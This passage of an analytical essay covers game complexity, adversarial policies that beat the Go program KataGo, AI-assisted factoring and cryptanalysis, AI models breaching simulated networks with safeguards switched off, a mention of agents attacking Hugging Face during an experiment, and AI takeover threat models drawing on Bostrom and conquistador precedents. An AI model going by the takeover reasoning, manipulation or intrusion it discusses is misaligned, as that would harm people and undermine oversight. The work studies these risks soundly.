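Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so their games can go on for an enormous number of moves. Nobody knows how to prove that the problem would still be intractable if a similar rule kept games on large boards short.

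The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with *n*, but in ordinary chess *n* is always 8. Ordinary chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so in principle a program could look up the best move in a table, like the one for conversations in Aaronson's essay. This table would also be far too big to store, but that follows from the number of positions, not from the theorem.

Checkers is EXPTIME-complete on *n* × *n* boards too, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved the ordinary game by proving that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved*, they worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of 39 trillion positions, which they compressed into 237 gigabytes. A second program then searched forwards from the opening until it reached positions in the database. Schaeffer had suspended the project in 1997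 for lack of computing power. When he resumed it in 2001, better computers took a month to repeat work that had taken years.

A huge number of possible moves doesn't make a game hard either. Fraenkel later illustrated this with nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Even a moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but the winning strategy is easy. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, so only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. A player who takes two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, and can then always win.

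Two people who know the winning strategy for nim play it equally well, and no machine can play it better. Chess is too hard for people to play perfectly, but regular enough that a machine can play it much better than they do.

### A lead of about a thousand points

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

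*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so *E* is 1/1.01, or about 99%. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of zero gives 50%. In noughts and crosses, a perfect program would draw every game against a careful child, so the two would have the same rating.

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the world's highest-rated player in December, at 2804. In May CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. Taken at face value, the gap of 988 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 99.7%, which is equivalent to Carlsen drawing about two games in 300 and losing the rest.

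However, these figures come from different pools of players, and the formula uses only rating differences within a pool. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. The same engine can also have very different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the starting pieces. So 988 is only a rough measure of the lead over Carlsen, though nobody doubts that it is very large.

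Stockfish is still not perfect. Stockfish (2026) reported that version 19, released in September, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which corresponds to an expected score of 56%. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so a perfect player could never lose a pair of games. Version 19 lost some pairs, though it won more than three times as many.

Stockfish makes some mistakes that a person might avoid. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as almost certainly winning. Its opponent, the engine Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to build a fortress, a defensive wall that Stockfish's strongest pieces could not get through. Human players can easily see that such a wall will hold.

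Even so, the best engines may be close to perfect play. SCCT (2025), a site run by enthusiasts, reported that 93% of the games in one event for top engines ended in draws. But a high share of draws doesn't prove that few mistakes remain, because engines that share a weakness won't exploit it in each other's play.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best-known example of such a blind spot is in the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo.

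The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but didn't use its weights. The adversary started with random play and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

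The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this protected version and got a second adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

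The second adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary scores 97% against KataGo, so by the Elo formula it should be about 600 points stronger, but amateurs beat it. To predict all these results, ratings would have to place KataGo above the amateurs, the amateurs above the adversary, and the adversary above KataGo. This is impossible, so a single rating can't fully describe how strong a program is.

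People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

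KataGo's developers responded by including positions from the attack in its training. The old adversary then lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. They also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. New adversaries still won many games:

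| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

For their third defence, they built a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the older design caused the weakness. Ring attacks also beat that program. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning through self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

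The defences cut attackers' win rates at 65,536 positions to well below the original 97%. But Go ought to be an easy place to defend a program, because KataGo is far better than people on average, its opponents can make only legal moves, and it trained against an opponent trying to win. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect that making AI systems reliable against attack will be hard elsewhere too.

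The ring attack has little to do with the theorem that Go, like chess, is intractable on large boards. KataGo failed to defend against it, though beginners can easily learn to do so. An impossibility proof is a poor guide to a machine's weaknesses if the machine fails at easy things that no theorem rules out. KataGo may lose to an amateur who has mastered the attack, but it still beats nearly everyone who doesn't know it.

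### Playing without a rook or a queen

Chess players have long evened out differences in skill by having the stronger player start without a piece, which they call giving odds. In recent years the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and other enthusiasts have adapted Leela Chess Zero to play this way. Their results show roughly how much missing material greater skill can make up for.

The most careful test took place in November 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Players with an average rating of 2166 played 31 games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 71% of the available points, which by the Elo formula corresponds to a rating of 2321, 155 above its opponents'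 average. In each game Leela lost, its opponent scored at least 97% for accuracy, measured by comparing the player's moves with Stockfish's.

Stronger players do worse than one might expect when they have little time. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, playing with an extra rook, lost a match to Leela 9½–4½ in games that started with three minutes per player. With only an extra knight, he lost 14–2. But he drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without its queen.

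In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the games, most of which gave each player three minutes plus one second per move. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose rating in fast chess is over 2700, won by 20 games to 14. He had lost more games than he won on his first day. Leela's performance rating against all its opponents at that speed was about 2600.

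More time helps the human a lot. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela at a slow time limit with an extra knight. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game to go, so he could no longer lose. After the games in Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that in slow chess Leela without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight for one rated about 2600. If he is right, Carlsen would score about 76% in slow games with an extra knight, and a rating lead of something like a thousand points would not make up for a missing knight against the best human player.

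Leela can win from these positions only because people make mistakes. A player who starts without a rook will almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent whatever they play, so a program that planned only for this worst case would have no basis for choosing one move over another. The odds versions of Leela instead choose moves that are hard for people to answer. They keep the position complicated and win the material back gradually. In the March games, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, despite starting with what would normally be an overwhelming advantage.

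There are limits to the handicaps that skill can overcome. Leela scored only 50% in five slow games in Jerusalem that it started without either of its knights, mostly against weaker players, though one of the draws was due to a computer crash. A player with only a king can't win, however skilled, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

### Beyond board games

Landgrebe and Smith discount machine victories in games like these because the rules are fixed. In chess and Go, both players can also see the whole position, and losing has few consequences. Each of these differences from ordinary life could make a machine's lead over people larger or smaller.

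Machines can play well even when some information is hidden. Wang and colleagues mention programs that have beaten professional poker players or can play Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. It won an average of about 15% of the larger compulsory bet per hand, but either player could lose 200 times that bet in a single hand. Luck therefore decided most individual hands, and a professional had a good chance of finishing an evening ahead. A similar advantage would be worth a lot to a company making thousands of small trades a day, but much less to a government deciding once whether to go to war.

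The first attack on KataGo depended on the exact scoring rules. The adversary won under a system designed for computers, which counted a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory as alive. Human players would normally have agreed to remove those stones, and KataGo would have won. Outside games, people can change the rules partway through, for example by passing a law, finding an ally or refusing to continue. This helps anyone who faces a machine trained for one fixed contest. But a machine with broader abilities could also look for actions its opponents hadn't considered, and it could act at any time.

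The consequences of failure matter most for learning. KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, and its losses harmed nobody. A machine could not learn to run a central bank this way, because its mistakes could cause recessions. Machines can practise quickly and safely, at little expense, where a computer can check the result, as in programming or formal mathematics, or where a good simulation exists. We should therefore expect their lead over humans to be largest in such fields and smaller where each attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous.

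People who want to beat a stronger machine face the same difficulty. Xiong lost repeatedly before he won, and the adversaries needed a huge number of games against unchanging copies of KataGo. With only one day, Xiong would have lost. Anyone who can get a copy of a machine can search for its weaknesses in private, but someone who first faces it in a real conflict may have only one attempt.

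## Codebreaking and network intrusion: what a limited advantage can do

Codebreakers usually get more than one attempt. They can record an encrypted message and work on it in private for years, and the sender may never learn whether they succeeded. Governments value codebreaking so much that the US National Security Agency (NSA) claims to be the country's largest employer of mathematicians, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

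Alan Turing spent much of the Second World War breaking German codes. The German army's Enigma machine had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, and a modern computer testing a billion a second would need about 5,000 years to try them all. Turing and his colleagues often found the day's setting within hours, because weaknesses in the machine's design and mistakes by its operators let them rule out nearly all the others. The machines they built for the search could do almost nothing else, but they helped the Allies.

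### The one-time pad

One kind of encryption, the one-time pad, is safe from any codebreaker, however intelligent. The sender and receiver first share a secret pad, which is a list of random letters as long as the message. The sender turns each letter of the message into a number from 0 to 25, adds the number for the matching letter of the pad, and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25. The receiver subtracts the pad to get the message back.

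With the pad QERVZD, the message ATTACK becomes QXKVBN. But with the pad NTFROK, the message DEFEND also becomes QXKVBN. For any six-letter message, exactly one pad would have produced that text, and every pad was equally likely. So for every message *m* of that length and every encrypted text *c*,

Pr(*m* | *c*) = Pr(*m*),

which means that seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the odds of any message. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. It assumes nothing about the eavesdropper's computing power, so it would hold even against a machine that could solve the halting problem.

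Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so the key has to be about as long as everything it protects. This makes the pad impractical for most purposes. An online shopper, for example, can't meet every shop in advance to exchange a long list of random numbers. Secrecy can also be lost if a spy photographs the pad or if the pad is used more than once. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some pads twice, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

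### Encryption that rests on unproved assumptions

Nearly all other encryption uses short keys, so a codebreaker with unlimited computing power could break it by trying every key. Its designers rely on making breaking it take an impractical amount of computation. The widely used RSA system, for example, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding those two factors from 8,633 is harder. A typical RSA key contains the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each, and anyone who found those primes could read the owner's messages.

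Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't change that. Most experts doubt that factoring is NP-hard, so it could turn out to be easy even if NP-hard problems aren't. Encryption also needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break, whereas P ≠ NP concerns only the hardest cases of a problem.

People therefore trust a cipher mainly because experts have tried to break it and failed. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) writes that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." But this evidence depends on the ability of those who tried, so a cipher's record against weaker codebreakers counts for less if a much better one comes along.

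### The factoring records

From February 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number on 3 September (PrimePages, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026), and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). Ivezic explains that AI coding agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and that the calculations used idle machines (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

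Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). At an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about half a million dollars.

The number of steps that the best published factoring method needs for a large number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, the 896-bit number required about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years, which an organisation with 10,000 chips could do in about a month. Ivezic reports that Weis similarly said 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large collections of GPUs. A 2,048-bit key, today's usual minimum, would take 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, or about a trillion GPU-years.

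The records didn't refute any theorem or require new mathematics. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes them as "faster engineering, not a math break". But people who still rely on 1,024-bit keys now face many more potential attackers. Those affected are mainly owners of old equipment, because web browsers stopped accepting such keys from websites about a decade ago.

### HAWK

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits. Breaking a cipher with *b* bits of strength takes about as much work as trying 2ᵇ keys. An 862-bit RSA key has about 74 bits of strength, according to *New RSA number factored*, and a 2,048-bit key has about 112.

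HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which show who sent a message or a software update and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Anthropic reported the attack on 28 July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

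Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps an attack takes from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's secrets. It also didn't contradict a proof, because HAWK's security had always depended on an unproved assumption. But the US government might otherwise have adopted HAWK as a standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding this weakness. As with the Riemann hypothesis, it is unclear how much the model could have done alone.

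### The Zero Energy network

Breaking into a computer network usually involves finding mistakes in its software or settings, not breaking its encryption. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can do this on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

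On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

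The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with attacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

The price would still matter if real networks were so much harder to break into that only 1% of attacks succeeded. At $168 an attempt, someone who tried a thousand networks would spend $168,000 and get into about ten. No theorem guaranteed that a carefully configured network would keep intruders out. Companies have relied partly on attacks taking days of work by scarce experts, and they can no longer count on that.

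### Discoveries that nobody has published

The most important recent results may be ones that outsiders can't examine. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had made major discoveries about breaking encryption, but much less sure what they were. Three days later Basu and Sabin pointed out that nobody had publicly demonstrated an AI that could break widely used modern encryption.

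Governments and companies have since confirmed part of this. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

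The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 5 December. It says researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods.

They haven't said which systems are affected, how much weaker those systems are, or what an attack would cost. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tries to work out which systems are affected. He noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves, an alternative to RSA with much shorter keys, but not RSA itself. He infers that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This is plausible,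 but Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't say so, and that none of the listed algorithms was approved for US national security systems anyway.

Other reports are closer to rumour. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a cipher broken once anyone finds an attack faster than it should allow, even if the attack would still take centuries. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government had briefed his company, and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Valsorda thinks RSA might be fine for now.

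Many people have confused these findings with the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind the main new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The papers describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and Anthropic says it poses no real-world risk today (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The joint statement says the secret weaknesses are unrelated to this work and don't affect the new standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says it remains confident in those standards.

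Even a full account of the secret findings might not show that AI had surpassed the best human codebreakers, because the best may work in secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a version of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors did, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Soghoian says the NSA may already have known about the new weaknesses, and that only people with access to classified information can tell whether it did.

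### Longer keys, patches and new standards

Longer keys can give defenders a large advantage. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes decryption roughly eight times slower for the key's owner, but by the formula above it makes factoring about a billion times harder. An attacker with a thousand times more computing power would still be far behind. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody finds a much faster way to factor, and more capable machines might find one.

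Replacements for the older systems already exist. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, call the news a big deal "but not the end of the world", and advise ordinary users to keep their software up to date. Whitehouse says that about 70% of UK internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the replacements in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems offline.

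The new standards also rest on unproved assumptions. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its published papers had made it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the standards over the long run. The article therefore stresses being able to replace any algorithm quickly, so that an organisation doesn't depend on one assumption remaining true.

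Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. A company that can test its own network for $168 can fix the problems it finds before anyone exploits them. Sometimes it can rule out many problems at once by proving that no input up to a set size can crash its software, as Claude did for the 123 libraries. Even a cleverer attacker would then have to find something the proof doesn't cover, such as a hardware fault or an employee who gives away a password.

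Attackers also exploit only a small share of known flaws. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the NCSC tells organisations to get ready for a large number of software fixes, which protect only those who install them.

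Whitehouse thinks the new discovery will remain "the domain of national security" and doesn't expect criminals to be able to use it. Governments might still use it, but whether reading a rival's messages gives them political or military power depends on much besides codebreaking. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. If an attack becomes practical in 2030, anyone who recorded a vulnerable message in 2026 will be able to read it, even if the sender switched to a stronger system the next day.

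## From greater intelligence to power: the dispute over strategic advantage

Turning greater intelligence into power also takes resources. A government that reads its rival's messages, for example, may lack the ships, money or allies to act on what it learns. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine might overcome such limits so completely that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Ordinary strategic advantages are much smaller. A company that takes half its rivals' customers has one, but it is still subject to a government that can tax it.

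Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks far better, as people think better than chimpanzees.

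A machine could have a large lead over people in speed of thought. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. The figure of a thousand is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many operations it would really take.

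*Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the skills he thinks would matter most to a machine that wanted control. They include improving its own intelligence, planning to overcome opposition and manipulating people. The machine wouldn't need all of them at the start, because if it were good enough at AI research, it might be able to give itself the others.

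### The lead over a rival

Success in a contest depends on being better than the other side, even when both are far from perfect. In June 1944 nobody could reliably forecast the weather over the English Channel a week ahead, but Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms on 6 June. German forecasters missed it, and Field Marshal Rommel went home for his wife's birthday.

Economists often describe contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. If two sides have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that the side with strength *a* wins is

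*p* = *a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ).

The result depends only on *m* and the ratio of the two strengths. The best possible performance doesn't appear anywhere.

The exponent *m* measures how strongly a difference in strength affects the outcome. If *m* is 0, every contest is a coin toss. If *m* is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its strength, so a side twice as strong as its only opponent wins 67% of the time. If *m* is 5, that side wins 97% of the time.

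The Elo formula for chess ratings is this formula with *m* = 1 and a strength that grows tenfold for every 400 rating points. It works because chess players play enough games for us to estimate their strength from the results. Wars are rare, no two take place under the same conditions, and a side that expects to lose often gives in before the fighting starts. Military strength also mixes soldiers, money, geography and morale, with no agreed way to add them up. Nobody can estimate *m* without measuring *a* and *b*, so nobody knows its value for real conflicts. Intelligence has no agreed unit either, so we can't put "twice as intelligent" into the formula.

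A large *m* doesn't necessarily favour the more intelligent side. Suppose, very roughly, that strength is skill multiplied by resources. A machine with ten times its opponents' skill and a hundredth of their resources is then a tenth as strong. It wins 9% of the time if *m* is 1, and about once in 100,000 contests if *m* is 5. Leela played with a similar handicap in Jerusalem, where it gave up both knights and only broke even.

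### A century of running time in 88 hours

Machines can make up for some of this by working in large numbers. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. According to *Live Science*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

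That comes to 880,000 hours of running time, which a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match. The comparison is loose, because many of the agents may have repeated one another's failed attempts, and nobody knows how many hours of a mathematician's work equal one hour of an agent's. It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

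Even so, a company with enough chips can put the equivalent of 10,000 specialists on one problem for four days whenever it likes, then move them all to a different problem the next morning, which no university could do with human researchers.

The proof didn't give OpenAI power over anyone, but the company could assign the same number of agents to a task that does bring power, such as breaking into networks. Other tasks benefit much less from additional agents. Wheat, for example, would still take months to ripen with 10,000 agents working on it.

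### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined, which some people think it would need to be. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire, each with a few hundred Spaniards at the start. Afonso de Albuquerque seized many of the main ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years.

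None of the conquistadors had overwhelming technology. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), points out that their guns took two minutes to reload and that they mostly fought with swords. Many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo thinks technology was essential but that experience and diplomacy mattered too. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle.

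The numbers for Mexico fit this description. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so only about one soldier in a hundred on his side was Spanish. His army faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

Critics answer that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec emperor. A few years before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor, whose sons fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, whose opponents had lived with the same illnesses for centuries, and that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the American empires far stronger than the invaders. One critic objects that a society that loses its chain of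 command and 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength. This objection to the arithmetic is reasonable, although smallpox also killed Cortés's allies.

The objection about allies changes the lesson more. The people of Tlaxcala were already enemies of the Aztecs and saw themselves as using Cortés to win their own war. The two armies in 1521 were roughly the same size, so the battle shows that a small group can end up in charge of a winning coalition, not that 1,000 men can defeat 200,000. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

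Kokotajlo also picked his cases from the winners. When someone asked him about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas until they starved, and added that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. A small force that has to win ten battles in a row, with a 67% chance in each, will succeed less than 2% of the time. Its chances improve a lot if each victory makes it stronger, but it still has to survive the early battles.

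Victims who have time to learn are much harder to conquer. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted the horse and kept the Spanish out of most of their land for more than two centuries. In 1853 Japan faced American warships it couldn't match, but it rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines and defeated Russia in 1905. People today have had years of warnings about AI, and they control the chips and electricity it runs on, whereas the conquistadors didn't depend on their victims for weapons. On the other hand, an AI could copy itself and share its methods quickly, while news of Cortés's methods took months to cross an ocean.

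The conquests show that a takeover doesn't need overwhelming force from the outset, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is. They also suggest that the danger could arise in ordinary politics, where an AI or its owners could gain power by being useful to one side of an existing quarrel.

### Intelligence without authority

Some sceptics doubt that AI will gain an advantage it could convert into power. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether it is possible, and that larger language models alone won't get there (*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, 2026). He considers the idea that AI systems will program far better versions of themselves to be old futurism that lets people avoid the technical details. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and cites an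 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face during an experiment in the summer of 2026.

Not knowing how to build something is a reason for doubt, but nobody knew how to build a working aeroplane in 1900 either. Newport's example also suggests that strategic advantage doesn't require superintelligence. He calls the agents in the attack a "relatively common technology" with some dangerous features added. If systems like these can break into a company by accident, someone who used them to attack deliberately might gain quite a lot.

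The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence brings control in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk about Bostrom's book. He grants that there is no reason to think people are anywhere near the natural limit of intelligence, which might be twice the human level or sixty thousand times. But he argues that Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could not have got his cat into its carrier however well he understood it. He also cites the Australian army's 1932 campaign against emus that were ruining crops. The birds scattered, and the soldiers, armed with machine guns, gave up after killing fewer than a thousand of about 20,000.

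Hawking, however, could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat. The Australians eventually found a better method, paying a bounty for each dead emu, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Both examples show that intelligence needs a physical means of acting, but they also show that an intelligent agent can ask or pay others to act for it. Cats have kept some freedom of movement, but people decide where they live and whether they breed.

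Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that power comes from authority and trust. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of fields. The person he was talking to replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. This definition makes it trivially true that a superintelligence would be powerful. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the claim needs evidence, since physicists have that skill and don't run the world.

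Patel thinks Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, built the first high-pressure steam engines and died poor, but Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects companies run by AI to outcompete others in normal commercial ways, and finds this more plausible than a single machine outwitting everyone.

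A reader of Patel's essay replied that his examples depend on talents that people rarely combine, such as political skill and a great physicist's knowledge of what physics makes possible. A machine could have both and run as thousands of copies that pursue the same goals. The reader makes a fair point about what such a machine could do but doesn't explain who would give it authority. Patel's own forecast may supply the answer. If companies run by AI outcompete the rest, their owners will hand over authority gradually, because each step is profitable.

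### "AI as normal technology"

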